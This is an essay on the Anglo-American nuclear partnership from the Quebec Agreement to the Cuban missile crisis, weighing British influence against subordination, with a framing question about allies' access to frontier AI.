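# Did nuclear partnership with the United States give Britain influence or make it subordinate, and what does the answer imply for allies given frontier AI access?

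## What counts as influence and what counts as subordination

The United States and Britain share nuclear weapon technology under two treaties. Under the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958, they exchange information about the design of nuclear weapons and, since a 1959 amendment, materials and components. Under the Polaris Sales Agreement of 1963, Britain has bought American submarine-launched missiles, first Polaris and later Trident. Hopkins and Young (2005) point out in *The Anglo-American 'Special Relationship'* that the United States has supplied strategic nuclear missiles to no other country.

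One common reading is that the nuclear partnership gave London a say in American policy that it would not otherwise have had. Another is that it left London too reliant on American supply to refuse what Washington wanted. Both could be true in different years or on different issues, so the argument has to go case by case. The same question now applies to AI, since Britain gets early access to the most capable American models.

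### What Britain received and what it kept

British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, but Congress ended nuclear sharing with Britain in 1946, and the 1958 agreement restored it. In the original text, *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (UK Government, 1958), each side undertook to pass on the secrets that it judged necessary to improve the other's "atomic weapon design, development and fabrication capability". Britain could also buy one complete submarine reactor, with fuel for ten years. The agreement ruled out any transfer of the weapons themselves, and either government could hold back whatever it thought would pose an unreasonable risk to its own security. In May 1959 the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told the Commons of an amendment that would let Britain buy parts of atomic weapons "other than the actual warheads" and allow nuclear materials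 to move in both directions. In his answer, printed in Hansard (1959), he called this a working out of "interdependence". Washington took that word to mean central coordination of the alliance's effort, while Macmillan, on Hopkins and Young's account, hoped the Americans would come to find it hard to decide anything without consulting Britain.

At Nassau in December 1962, President Kennedy agreed to supply Britain with Polaris missiles "on a continuing basis", having just cancelled an air-launched missile that Britain was counting on. In return, Macmillan assigned the British force to NATO, except where "supreme national interests" were at stake. Both phrases are in the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*. The treaty that followed, the UK Government's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963), obliged the United States to provide missiles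 "less warheads" in whatever quantities Britain required. Britain paid the American contract price plus 5 per cent towards development. In 1982 the two governments extended these terms to Trident II for a fixed development contribution of $116 million, according to the UK Government's *Acquisition by the United Kingdom of the Trident II Weapon System* (1983). Stoddart's *The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement and the 1980 Trident Decision* (2008) treats the 1958 and 1963 agreements as essential to the Trident negotiations.

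Britain built the submarines, made the warheads and kept the decision to fire, so the UK Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, written for Parliament in 2024, describes the deterrent as "operationally independent". The word "operationally" limits the claim. A British prime minister can order a launch without asking anyone, but Britain could not keep the force going for decades without American help, or at least not at a price any government has wanted to pay. Britain is therefore dependent, in the sense that it relies on American supply it could not replace quickly or affordably.

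In 1987 an officer on the British defence staff assessed how secure Britain's supply from the United States was, in a memorandum now public as *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987* (2024). The officer thought the Polaris terms were as tight as Britain could reasonably expect, but they did not guarantee that Washington would carry on if it came to believe that the arrangement harmed its interests or that British capabilities had fallen too low. By the officer's account, the Americans had already withdrawn help on everything except basic technology once, when Britain stopped nuclear testing between 1963 and 1971. They restored it after Britain resumed testing and showed that it could finish a warhead for Chevaline, its own upgrade of Polaris.

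The legal position has improved since then. The provisions on materials and equipment used to lapse unless the two governments renewed them, most recently every ten years, but an amendment signed on 25 July 2024 removed the end date (IPFM, *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement*, 2024). However, the Ministry of Defence memorandum confirms that the two sides will settle any disagreement by consultation, with no outside body to appeal to. Each party also still judges its own risk, so much still depends on goodwill.

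### Four questions for any case

Influence, as the word is used from here on, is a change in what Washington did that would not have happened without British pressure or advice. Subordination is Britain following an American choice that it would otherwise have rejected, because refusal would put at risk something it depended on. Both definitions turn on what would have happened otherwise. Summits, warm letters and a seat in the room are therefore weak evidence by themselves, and so is the mere fact that the two governments ended up on the same side. For a claim of influence, four things need answers:

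1. What did Washington intend before Britain spoke?
2. What did it do afterwards?
3. Would it have done so anyway?
4. Was the nuclear tie the channel, rather than shared interests, bases, intelligence or friendship?

American intentions are easiest to establish from papers written before the British approach, though members of an administration seldom all agree, and a British argument may only have helped a faction that was already winning. Only actions count as evidence of what Washington did afterwards, since a president can send a soothing reply and change nothing. Whether Washington would have acted anyway is usually the hardest to judge, because Congress, the Soviet Union, other allies and the budget also affected American policy at the time.

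Enthusiasts for the partnership most often skip the question of whether Britain's influence came through the nuclear link or through another channel. Hopkins and Young list intelligence, monetary cooperation and Britain's use as an "unsinkable aircraft carrier" alongside the nuclear link. They also note that David Ormsby Gore, the British ambassador under Kennedy, was the president's friend. If Ormsby Gore talked Kennedy out of something, the missiles may have had nothing to do with it. We can test this by looking at who made the argument and what they knew, and by checking whether Britain got a similar hearing before 1958 or West Germany got one without a comparable nuclear deal.

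A nuclear tie might give Britain influence in two ways. Britain could threaten to withhold something the Americans needed, or the exchange could give British officials knowledge and contacts that made their advice worth hearing. According to the 1987 memorandum, Britain had very little it could threaten to withhold. The United States had never depended on Britain in nuclear matters to any significant extent and was not likely to. Britain had recently lent it some tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads, but the amount was a tiny share of American needs. Britain's technical contributions had been helpful, but none "could have been used as a bargaining counter". This is one officer's judgement, in a paper about British vulnerability, and it may understate what the British laboratories contributed. But it was candid and private, and the officer had every reason to know whether Britain had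 bargaining power. Where the nuclear tie did produce influence, it probably did so through knowledge and contacts.

British compliance needs the same test in reverse. We need to know what London intended before Washington spoke, what it did afterwards, and whether it would have done so anyway. If it did give way, we also need to know whether it was protecting the nuclear supply or was worried about the pound, intelligence or the alliance in general. Ministers may drop an idea because they expect an American objection. In that case the archives will contain no American demand, and the evidence, if there is any, will be in abandoned British drafts. A government can also avoid both obeying and refusing. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Kim, 2025) describes "demand evasion", where a client state avoids answering its patron's repeated request and escapes punishment for it. If Britain stalled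 successfully on an issue, it was not subordinate on that issue, even if it never said no.

Whether Britain influenced an American decision can depend on small facts, as an invented case shows. Suppose that a president plans to start patrols by nuclear-armed bombers over the Norwegian Sea on 1 March. In February the prime minister objects, and the patrols start in June. A January order with the March date on it establishes the president's intention. But if air force records show that the bombers' new radios were not ready until May, the delay would have happened anyway, and Britain had no influence on it. If instead the radios were ready in February and the president postponed the flights only because of the British objection, Britain delayed the patrols by three months. If the president gave way because the bombers had to refuel in Scotland, Britain's influence came from its bases. If the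 reason was that British warhead designers, working from shared American data, had found a fault in the bomb's safety mechanism, it came from the nuclear partnership.

Britain is subordinate when the nuclear partnership causes it to give in to American wishes against its own judgment. For example, the United States might ask for refuelling rights in Scotland for its patrols, and the British cabinet might decide to refuse. If an American official then remarks that next year's missile components are under review, and the cabinet changes its mind because of the remark, the partnership has made Britain subordinate. If the cabinet had wanted the patrols all along because it feared Soviet submarines, it simply agreed with the Americans, and the remark made no difference.

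### Four levels of voice

A government can have a voice in a decision without changing it, and some forms of voice are stronger than others. The Polaris treaty illustrates three of them on a small scale. The weakest is being informed. The American project officer must notify the British one when the final inspection of each item will take place. Consultation is stronger, and means being told or asked before a decision without a right to stop it. The British officer may watch the inspection and offer advice, but the American inspector's decision is final. The strongest of the three is shaping technical detail. The treaty set up a Joint Steering Task Group to advise on equipment modified for British needs and on the fit between British and American parts. The group was to meet about every three months, alternately in each country.

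The highest level is a veto, a right to prevent a decision by withholding consent. Britain once held one over American-supplied weapons. In 1958 the United States agreed to supply intermediate-range missiles and their warheads, and the text published by the UK Government (1958) makes their launch "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments". Neither the Mutual Defence Agreement nor the Polaris treaty contains a comparable veto. Under the vetoes they do contain, neither government may pass the other's nuclear secrets to a third country without permission, and Britain may not let outsiders use the missiles or accompanying documents without American consent.

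A higher level of voice does not guarantee more influence. Being consulted on whether to go to war gives an ally more influence than voting on missile fittings, and an ally that hears of a plan early enough may change it without any formal right to do so. A government can also sit on joint committees for sixty years and get its equipment modified to order without changing American arms control policy.

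### What theories of alliance predict for Britain

The best-known account of the risks an ally runs is Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), which takes its two main terms, abandonment and entrapment, from Michael Mandelbaum. Abandonment means that an ally leaves or fails to provide support when it is due. Entrapment means getting dragged into a conflict over an ally's interests that one does not share, or shares only in part. Reducing one danger increases the other. A state that fully backs its ally is less likely to lose it, but the ally may grow more aggressive because it knows it has that support. A state that keeps its distance is less likely to be dragged into a conflict but more likely to be abandoned.

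Weaker allies usually worry more about abandonment than entrapment. But Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue that they can also fear entrapment when the stronger ally's actions endanger them and they have little control over that ally. Britain in the 1950s fits this well. Hopkins and Young describe London urging restraint in the two crises between America and China over the islands of Quemoy and Matsu, when Britain was increasingly exposed to Soviet nuclear attack.

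Snyder's theory implies that Britain had weak leverage. A state gains bargaining power over an ally by keeping its commitment loose and ambiguous, and Britain committed itself firmly when it built its submarines around American missiles. But Snyder also thought the dilemma was mild in a world of two superpowers. The European allies depended directly on the United States, which needed them indirectly, to contain Soviet power. Neither side was likely to leave the alliance, so by his reasoning Britain could disagree with Washington fairly safely.

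Washington could, however, cut nuclear help without leaving the alliance. If the 1987 memorandum is right, Washington did roughly that after 1963, while NATO carried on. Britain therefore had something to lose that other European members did not, and Snyder's reassurance does not cover that loss. Adjusted for this, the theory predicts that Britain would dissent openly on most subjects but be much more cautious whenever the supply of missiles or warhead information was up for renewal.

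In a 1991 article, James Morrow describes alliances between unequal states as trades of autonomy for security. Morrow defines security as the ability to preserve the parts of the status quo that a state values, and autonomy as the ability to pursue changes that it wants. Strong states tend to have more security than they need, and weak states can get some of it by giving up some autonomy, for example by providing bases or coordinating their foreign policy with the patron's. Morrow counted 16 asymmetric alliances and 26 symmetric ones in the nineteenth century, and 60 and 62 in the twentieth, and found that the asymmetric alliances lasted longer on average in both centuries.

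For Britain this predicts a durable partnership and a steady flow of concessions on matters that Washington cared about. The partnership has been durable. The concessions are harder to classify, because a government may make them willingly to keep a bargain it still thinks worthwhile. By the definition above, it is still subordinate if it would have refused them without the supply. Morrow argues that accepting this sort of subordination can be sensible. A more recent article, *With or without you* (2025), adds that junior allies who accept it still try to limit their dependence on the patron. Britain's insistence on designing its own warheads looks like an example, although the 1987 memorandum suggests another motive, since the Americans shared more with a partner who could do the work alone.

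In his 1971 essay *The Big Influence of Small Allies*, Robert Keohane asked why weak states so often got their way with Washington. He argued that they bargained government to government and, at the same time, dealt directly with the parts of the American bureaucracy that wanted something from them and courted American public opinion and private interests. These tactics worked because American leaders believed so firmly in their alliances that they could not credibly threaten to drop a member. James, in *Influencing the United States*, has since regrouped the tactics from the junior ally's side as bargaining, lobbying and "bonding". Shapiro (2024), in *America's Ally Problem*, similarly argues that allies can ignore American wishes because they lobby well and Washington cares a great deal about leadership and its own credibility.

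On Keohane's account, British influence should appear mainly below the level of presidents and prime ministers, among the navies and weapons laboratories, where the Polaris treaty put each country's liaison staff in the other's offices. Britain should do best where an American agency already wanted the same thing, and worse in direct bargaining, because an ally that never threatens to be difficult has little to bargain with.

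Keohane and Morrow disagree about how arms supply affects the balance between patron and client. If allies give up autonomy in exchange for security, then more American equipment should mean more British compliance. Spindel (2023), in *Arms for influence?*, found the opposite in a set of American arms sales. The weapons gave Washington no leverage, and the junior partner could extract more by making an issue of loyalty. Britain is a hard test of that finding because it never found another seller of strategic missiles, while most buyers of American arms could in principle buy elsewhere.

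## From wartime veto to the 1958 agreement

Britain gained its strongest formal right over the American bomb fifteen years before it received any American warhead designs. Churchill and Roosevelt signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943, pooling their atomic work for the rest of the war. They promised never to use the weapon against each other, and added that "we will not use it against third parties without each other's consent". This gave Britain a veto over the use of every American bomb against third parties, wherever the aircraft carrying it took off. In return Churchill gave up a good deal, including any claim to postwar commercial benefits beyond what the president considered fair.

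### A veto that nobody used

On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, a British member of the Combined Policy Committee, which oversaw the partnership, warned London that the Americans would soon want its view on using the bomb. According to *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009), Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, then discussed what form the consent should take but hardly discussed whether to give it. Churchill initialled the text on 1 July, and three days later Wilson told the committee that Britain "concurred in the use of the T. A. weapon against Japan" (Combined Policy Committee, 1945). T. A. stood for Tube Alloys, the British code name for the project. The consent was unconditional, so it covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any later targets.

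Historians have explained this ease in two ways. The official historians John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing thought British leaders knew their opinion hardly counted, and hoped that agreeing readily would help preserve the partnership after the war. Martin Sherwin and others think Churchill wanted the bomb for its effect on the Soviet Union, and pressed its wartime use because that was his best argument for continued collaboration. Hymans objects that both accounts treat Britain as if its leaders all held the same view. Anderson had serious doubts, and so did Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, suggested to the American secretary of war, on his own initiative, that Japan be given 48 hours' warning. Churchill involved so few people that such doubts never became policy. When Anderson asked him to include more, he wrote "What can they do about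 it?" in the margin. Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill days before Hiroshima, had known nothing about the weapon.

The veto therefore gave Britain no influence in 1945, since the Americans did what they already meant to do. Britain was not subordinate either, because Churchill wanted the same thing. Nobody can know whether a British refusal would have stopped the attacks, although the Americans did ask for Britain's consent.

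### How Britain lost the consent clause

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both sides chose to end it. Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister again promised "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945, but cooperation broke down within months. The usual explanation is the McMahon Act of 1946. *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship* (Holmes, 2016) describes the Act as forbidding the exchange of nuclear information with any foreign power.

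But the Truman administration was already backing away. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal history by R. Gordon Arneson, the State Department's atomic energy adviser, records that American officials argued in the spring of 1946 that any new agreement would have to go on the United Nations' public register. They were also reluctant to help build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack. Attlee protested that Britain had given up its own work at home during the war and was now entitled to help. Truman answered that the promised cooperation had only meant basic science. The McMahon Act turned this reluctance into law, so even a friendly president could not reverse it without Congress.

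Britain still had uranium to trade. Under a July 1946 deal, the two countries split new ore equally. British stocks grew to about 3,200 tons, far more than the country could use, while the American bomb programme ran short. The Combined Policy Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) record Robert Lovett, a senior State Department official, telling colleagues that many in Congress wanted to make uranium a condition of Marshall aid. His department opposed this because it expected a bad reaction in Europe and did not believe that any British government would give up such an asset for a sum that would do little to relieve its financial crisis. Lovett also warned that Congress would probably take the matter up if talks with the British failed.

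In January 1948 the three governments adopted a *modus vivendi*, an informal working arrangement that needed no Senate vote. It ended the consent clause, gave the United States all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years and ran down the British stockpile. In exchange, Britain got nine agreed areas of information-sharing, all within the limits of American law. Lovett (1948) told Congress in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State* that the exchange was "heavily loaded in our favor". He said the British delegates had arrived with cabinet instructions not to ship "a single pound" of uranium. The delegates changed their position after the Americans explained how short of ore the United States was, and after going home to consult ministers.

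Lovett was trying to persuade suspicious legislators to accept the deal, so some of this may be boasting, but the terms support his account. Arneson later added that Washington shared less in practice than Britain wanted. Britain had given up both its veto and a scarce raw material for rather little.

It is less clear whether this counts as subordination. Britain departed from its original intentions, and it needed Marshall aid. But the State Department had decided not to tie the ore to the aid, and British ministers may have accepted Lovett's argument that a shortage of American bombs endangered Britain too. In 1948 the United States was not providing Britain with any nuclear supplies that it could cut off. If atomic matters swayed the cabinet, ministers were acting on the hope of American help, and they received little of it over the next ten years.

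### Truman's word and the British bases

Britain's lack of a veto began to matter in November 1950, when Chinese forces were driving the Americans back in Korea and Truman gave a press conference that left the impression he was considering using the bomb. Attlee flew to Washington for talks. The American position paper noted that Truman had not authorised the bomb's use, and advised him to make no commitment that would restrict American action.

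Truman nearly ignored the advice. On 7 December, after a private talk with Attlee, he told the full meeting that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing. Truman said no, because a man's word was not "made any better by writing it down" (Jessup, 1950, *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large*). The next day his advisers took him aside, and Lovett, by then at the Pentagon, reminded him how much the old consent clause had disturbed senators. Arneson drafted a weaker statement for the communiqué, saying that Truman hoped the world would never need the bomb and wished to keep the prime minister informed of developments. The University of Toronto Libraries' *Truman-Attlee Discussions* describes the change from "consult" to "inform" as deliberate ambiguity, which then troubled the Canadians as well.

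The two sides then argued about the minutes. The British kept Truman's original promise in their own files but, as Jessup recorded, removed it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans. When Anthony Eden later raised the promise as foreign secretary, American officials told him it had been personal and did not bind the US government. Eden agreed, according to a record published by the National Security Archive. Attlee had sought a right to be consulted but obtained only a stated wish to keep him informed. As far as the American papers show, he did not prevent an atomic attack either, because Truman had not decided on one.

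Churchill complained in Parliament that Attlee's report of the talks added little to the communiqué (Hansard, 1950). He had signed the Quebec Agreement and knew what Britain had lost. When he pressed Attlee about it in early 1951, British officials worked closely with the Americans on how to answer him, according to *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation* (Jones, 2011), which covers the argument up to 1954.

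Britain had more success over the bases. American bombers had been flying from England since 1948, and if they attacked the Soviet Union, Soviet bombs would probably fall on England first. Attlee's government obtained an understanding about the use of the bases, and Churchill had it confirmed publicly after he returned to office. The communiqué of 9 January 1952 made their use in an emergency "a matter for joint decision" by the two governments "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time" (Truman Library, 1952).

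On paper this was a veto again, though it applied only on British soil and did not cover bombers based elsewhere. Macmillan told the Commons in 1960 that the understanding was not limited to nuclear weapons (Hansard, *United States Bases, United Kingdom*). But when an MP asked in December 1957 which part of it governed putting the American bases on fifteen-minute alert, Macmillan replied that it was not concerned with readiness at all (Hansard, 1957). The closing phrase about circumstances also left open who would speak to whom, and how quickly.

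Throughout these years, the United States kept the larger decision about whether to use atomic weapons to itself. In December 1953 Eisenhower told Churchill that if the communists deliberately broke the Korean armistice, he would expect to strike military targets with atomic weapons. Churchill could object, but he had no right to prevent it. Jones nevertheless argues that British views could restrain the Americans, who were impatient with British caution but knew they would need allied support in a general war. This argument suggests that Britain had a capacity for influence, but it doesn't show that any particular attack would otherwise have gone ahead. The period still provides a baseline for judging the 1958 agreement, because whatever hearing Britain got on these matters before then came through its airfields and its value as an ally, while American law kept warhead designs from it.

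### Suez

Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956. Britain and France invaded that autumn under a secret plan with Israel, and Eisenhower opposed the invasion. As holders of sterling sold it, his administration refused to support British borrowing from the International Monetary Fund until Britain agreed to withdraw. Eden, now prime minister, accepted a ceasefire on 6 November. On 21 December, as the last troops were leaving, the US Treasury agreed to ease Britain's financial difficulties.

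Suez is about as clear a case of subordination as the period offers. Eden also faced opposition at home and at the United Nations, but his government abandoned its chosen policy largely because it needed American money. The nuclear relationship had almost nothing to do with it. The two countries were discussing submarine reactors and American bombs for RAF aircraft, but Britain did not yet rely on either, so Washington had little to gain by threatening to withhold them, and pressure on the pound worked far faster.

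Suez makes British behaviour after 1958 harder to interpret. Macmillan was chancellor during the run on sterling, and on 22 November 1956, with British troops still in Egypt, he told the cabinet that he hoped to restore close relations with Washington. This was more than a year and a half before the Mutual Defence Agreement. When he later sided with the Americans as prime minister, he may have been protecting Britain's nuclear supply, but he may equally have been remembering the run on sterling, or doing what he had wanted to do anyway.

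His policy also had older roots. *Managing the Americans* (2007) traces a British strategy of "power-by-proxy", using American strength for British purposes because Britain could no longer afford its world role. Labour ministers held the idea in the 1940s, and Eden turned it into a strategy. Macmillan took it over in 1957 but came to doubt that he could rely on the Americans to make it work. Someone who looked only at the years after 1958 would see British loyalty and American missiles, and could easily assume that the missiles explained the loyalty.

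### What reopened nuclear sharing

Eisenhower already thought the McMahon Act had been a mistake. Congress had loosened it slightly in 1954, but the legislators who oversaw atomic energy closely guarded the remaining secrets, and Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, was unsympathetic to the British. Eisenhower and Macmillan agreed at Bermuda in March 1957 to station American Thor missiles in Britain, but the United States still did not share its warhead designs.

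The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. Americans had assumed they were ahead, and the rocket that carried Sputnik could presumably carry a warhead to the United States. Within a week, Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower proposing that the two countries pool their efforts. At almost the same time, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England. Macmillan played down the danger because he feared a full account would scare Congress away from sharing secrets.

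Macmillan was in Washington before the end of the month. In the Declaration of Common Purpose of 25 October, Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. Macmillan would have liked to call it a "Declaration of Inter-Dependence", but the title seemed too dramatic. The two governments understood inter-dependence differently. The leaders also set up nine technical subcommittees, on subjects ranging from warheads to electron tubes. Eisenhower told Macmillan that he would hold back only a few exceptionally secret applications. Some of his officials thought he was too generous and worried about what Congress would say.

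The dates do not quite support the view, often repeated, that the British hydrogen bomb brought this about. Britain's first thermonuclear tests, in May and June 1957, yielded about 0.3 and 0.2 megatons, well short of the megaton its designers wanted. The first test to exceed a megaton was on 8 November, two weeks after Eisenhower made his promise. By October the Americans knew that Britain had been testing atomic bombs since 1952 and was on its way to a hydrogen bomb, but they did not yet have proof that its hydrogen bomb worked well.

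British capability mattered more once Congress took up the promise. The amended law allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, and Britain was the only one that had. That condition gave Macmillan a reason to refuse to stop testing until he had the agreement. Eisenhower signed the amendment on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day.

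The bases also made Britain useful to the United States, because America's intercontinental missiles were not ready and its Thor missiles could reach the Soviet Union only from Europe. The head of the RAF thought the Thors highly vulnerable to attack, but ministers accepted them for their political value. Some American officials wanted to place the missiles under NATO's supreme commander, but Britain kept the arrangement bilateral, conceding only a vague reference to the North Atlantic Treaty.

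Neither American air bases nor alarm over Sputnik can explain why Britain received warhead designs and France did not, since France also had the bases and Sputnik threatened both countries equally. But France had not tested a bomb, and would not until 1960. Britain's wartime partnership with the United States probably counted as well, as did American doubts about French security. Alarm over Sputnik does explain the timing, because Eisenhower had wanted to share more for years and now had an argument that Congress would accept.

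Contacts among scientists, officers and intelligence officials in both countries had made an agreement easier to reach. William Penney, who ran the British weapons laboratory, often dined with old Manhattan Project colleagues when he visited America, and learned a good deal from them. The two countries also kept exchanging atomic intelligence after 1946. These people could not change the law, but once Eisenhower had decided to try to change it, they worked out what the two sides could usefully exchange. This resembles the influence Keohane described, in which a small ally finds the part of the American government that already agrees with it.

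The Americans also tried to use the bargaining to get the technology of Britain's Calder Hall power reactors. Britain insisted that American companies pay royalties for it. The American side was divided, because the Pentagon did not want a commercial question in a military agreement.

Britain did influence Washington in 1957 and 1958. Macmillan would probably have got much less without Sputnik, and he would have had little claim to warhead designs without a British weapons programme. The administration, shaken by Sputnik, could easily have settled for closer cooperation across NATO, but Macmillan pressed at the right moment for a bilateral exchange of designs. This influence led to the nuclear partnership, so the partnership cannot explain it.

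At the technical meetings that followed, the American delegation called a recess when Penney's colleague William Cook described two British devices. The Americans had not expected the British to know so much about boosting, a way of raising a bomb's yield with a little fusion fuel. Britain's own designs had earned it entry to the partnership, but it soon found American ones more convenient. The Americans handed over details of nine weapons, and Britain adopted one, the Mark 28 hydrogen bomb, altered to meet British safety rules and renamed Red Snow.

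### The Murphy–Dean Agreement

Macmillan also wanted to settle how a "joint decision" to use nuclear weapons would work. He suggested talks to Eisenhower on 24 April 1958, and on 7 June Robert Murphy of the State Department and Sir Patrick Dean of the Foreign Office signed the US and UK governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958). Under the report's procedure, if the Soviet Union attacked, the president and the prime minister would speak to each other personally and decide together whether to commit the nuclear forces in Britain.

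The procedure applied to American strategic bombers in Britain, to the Thor missiles that the RAF was about to receive, and to RAF medium bombers carrying certain nuclear weapons, but not to American forces elsewhere. Washington also kept the right to move its aircraft out of Britain, so if a prime minister refused consent, the bombers could leave and attack from another country. The American commander could launch his alert force on warning of an attack, before the leaders had spoken, provided the aircraft turned back at a set line unless they received further orders. A prime minister who doubted the warning would have had very little time to argue once the bombers were in the air.

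Censors have removed the words that describe the RAF bombers' weapons, but *A matter of joint decision* (Jones, 2024), a history of the agreement based on newly released papers, makes clear that the missing words refer to British forces armed with American warheads. Britain did not yet have enough bombs for all its aircraft, so some were to carry American ones, and those aircraft could not go into action without the president's consent. An aide-memoire of May 1958, *Launching of Nuclear Reprisal*, had described the whole medium bomber force as under "the sole control of the United Kingdom Government", but a month later that was true only of the aircraft with British bombs.

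Jones therefore considers the agreement highly significant for what it reveals about Britain's "purported" nuclear independence in the late 1950s. He also finds that much of the pressure for it was domestic. The government needed its own retaliation procedures, and MPs wanted an agreement on consultation with the Americans. Macmillan got a written procedure with the president's name in it, which Attlee had failed to get from Washington, but the same document gave the president a veto over part of the RAF.

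By 1958 Britain had given up the chance to use its full force alone in order to have a larger force sooner. But the procedures left out RAF bombers with British weapons, which a prime minister could still send without asking anyone. Holmes's conclusion that the 1958 arrangements completely ended Britain's pursuit of an independent deterrent is therefore too strong.

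## Berlin, Cuba and Skybolt, 1960 to 1962

The nuclear agreement of 1958 did little at first to bring Macmillan into American decisions about the Soviet Union. In May 1960 the American, Soviet, British and French leaders met in Paris, two weeks after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Macmillan could not persuade Eisenhower to make a conciliatory gesture to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and the summit collapsed. Ruane (2003), reviewing Nigel Ashton's *Kennedy, Macmillan and the Cold War*, reports Ashton's view that Macmillan now accepted Britain could not shift American Cold War policy alone. Macmillan sought membership of the European Economic Community partly as a hedge.

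The next test was Berlin in 1961, when Khrushchev was threatening to give East Germany control of the routes into the western half of the city. Macmillan and his foreign secretary, Lord Home, wanted talks. Kennedy did not rule them out, but he put more weight on a firm military message. *Lord Home and Anglo-American Relations, 1961-1963* (Holt, 2005) reports that in April and again in June, Home urged the Americans to negotiate. He and Macmillan also disliked American plans for military probes, which they feared could start a war by accident. As refugees poured out of East Berlin that summer, the two men decided to do nothing conspicuous, in case Washington blamed Britain for a weak policy. The Berlin Wall went up in August and greatly eased tensions. By December Home was worrying that the Americans were "almost too keen" on negotiating. Washington had moved towards the British position,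 but probably more because of the wall than because of British argument.

Britain had a little more influence on American policy in Laos, where Kennedy was considering military intervention in a civil war. Macmillan raised concerns when they met at Key West in March 1961, and Kennedy then scaled down the planning. Holt notes that Ashton and Ormsby Gore, the ambassador in Washington, thought Macmillan had reinforced doubts Kennedy already held. The failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April gave Kennedy another reason to distrust military solutions.

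### London hears about Cuba

Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. British intelligence officials who happened to be visiting Washington heard the news three days later, according to Twigge and Scott's *The Other Other Missiles of October*. Kennedy told Ormsby Gore in person on 21 October, after he had settled on a naval blockade. The next morning the American ambassador in London, David Bruce, took Macmillan a letter from Kennedy. In his diary, published by the National Security Archive (1962), Bruce called the letter "a recital of what steps Mr. Kennedy expected to take". Kennedy invited Macmillan to discuss it, but was due to announce the blockade on television that evening.

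Kennedy and Macmillan spoke by telephone at 12:30 a.m. London time, just after Kennedy's speech. In the British transcript, The National Archives' *Kennedy & Macmillan talk about Cuba*, Macmillan asked whether Kennedy meant to "occupy Cuba and have done with it" or let the matter drag on. He did not urge restraint, and said that in his long experience weakness had come from not using enough strength at the start. He also asked about a conference with Khrushchev. Kennedy explained that an invasion force would take about a week to assemble and that an attack would invite a Soviet move on Berlin. The American note of the call, the JFK Library's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation Between President Kennedy and Prime Minister Macmillan* (1962), adds that Kennedy promised not to invade until the two had spoken again.

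On 24 October 1962 Kennedy asked Macmillan directly whether he should invade Cuba. Macmillan wanted time to think, and replied the next day that events had gone too far for an invasion and that Kennedy should try to get his way by other means. In three days Macmillan had gone from hinting that Kennedy should act decisively to pleading for patience. Kennedy was already trying other means, so the reply did not change what he did.

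By the call on the evening of 26 October, Kennedy was talking of "hard decisions" if work on the missile sites continued for another 48 hours. The JFK Library's *President Kennedy's telephone call with British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan* records three ideas that Macmillan raised. The great powers could guarantee Cuba's territory, as they had once guaranteed Belgium's. U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, could take a team to Cuba and make sure the missiles stayed out of action during talks. Britain could also put its Thor missiles out of action for the same period, to help the Russians save face. Kennedy said he would look into the Thor idea and promised to telephone before doing anything drastic.

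### The ambassador's advice

The best-known claim for British influence concerns Ormsby Gore, the British ambassador, who saw Kennedy often during the crisis. In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy (1969) described an evening at the White House on 23 October when the ambassador worried that the navy planned to stop Soviet ships too far out, about 800 miles from Cuba. He argued that a closer line would give Khrushchev a few more hours to think. The president agreed, telephoned his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, and had the line brought in to 500 miles. If this account is accurate, a British official's objection led the president to change an American military plan within minutes.

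In a transcript published by the National Security Archive, McNamara described two Soviet ships as nearing "the barrier" during the quarantine, when they were some 500 miles from Cuba. But this is equally consistent with the line having been there from the start, and some historians doubt that it ever moved. McNamara also warned that he was estimating the ships' positions by dead reckoning, from their last known course and speed. The estimates were wrong, because Khrushchev had ordered most of the ships carrying weapons to turn back on 23 October, before Ormsby Gore made his suggestion. A closer line may have lowered the risk of a clash with the ships that kept coming, but Khrushchev had already made his main decision without the extra time.

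Ormsby Gore also urged Kennedy to publish the aerial photographs of the missile sites, because many people in Britain suspected the Americans of exaggerating. The administration did release them, but the American embassy in London seems to have already given British journalists copies, so Ormsby Gore probably had more influence on how the photographs were presented than on the decision to release them. In both cases Kennedy was listening to an old friend whose judgement he trusted, and the warhead agreement played no obvious part.

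### The Thor missiles

Britain had 60 Thor missiles, each with a 1.44-megaton warhead and a range of 1,500 miles. The RAF operated them, while American officers kept custody of the warheads. The two governments had agreed in 1958 that any launch would be a joint decision, so it required two keys, a British one to start the launch sequence and an American one to arm the warhead. Neither the keys nor the Murphy–Dean procedure gave Britain any say over an American attack on Cuba.

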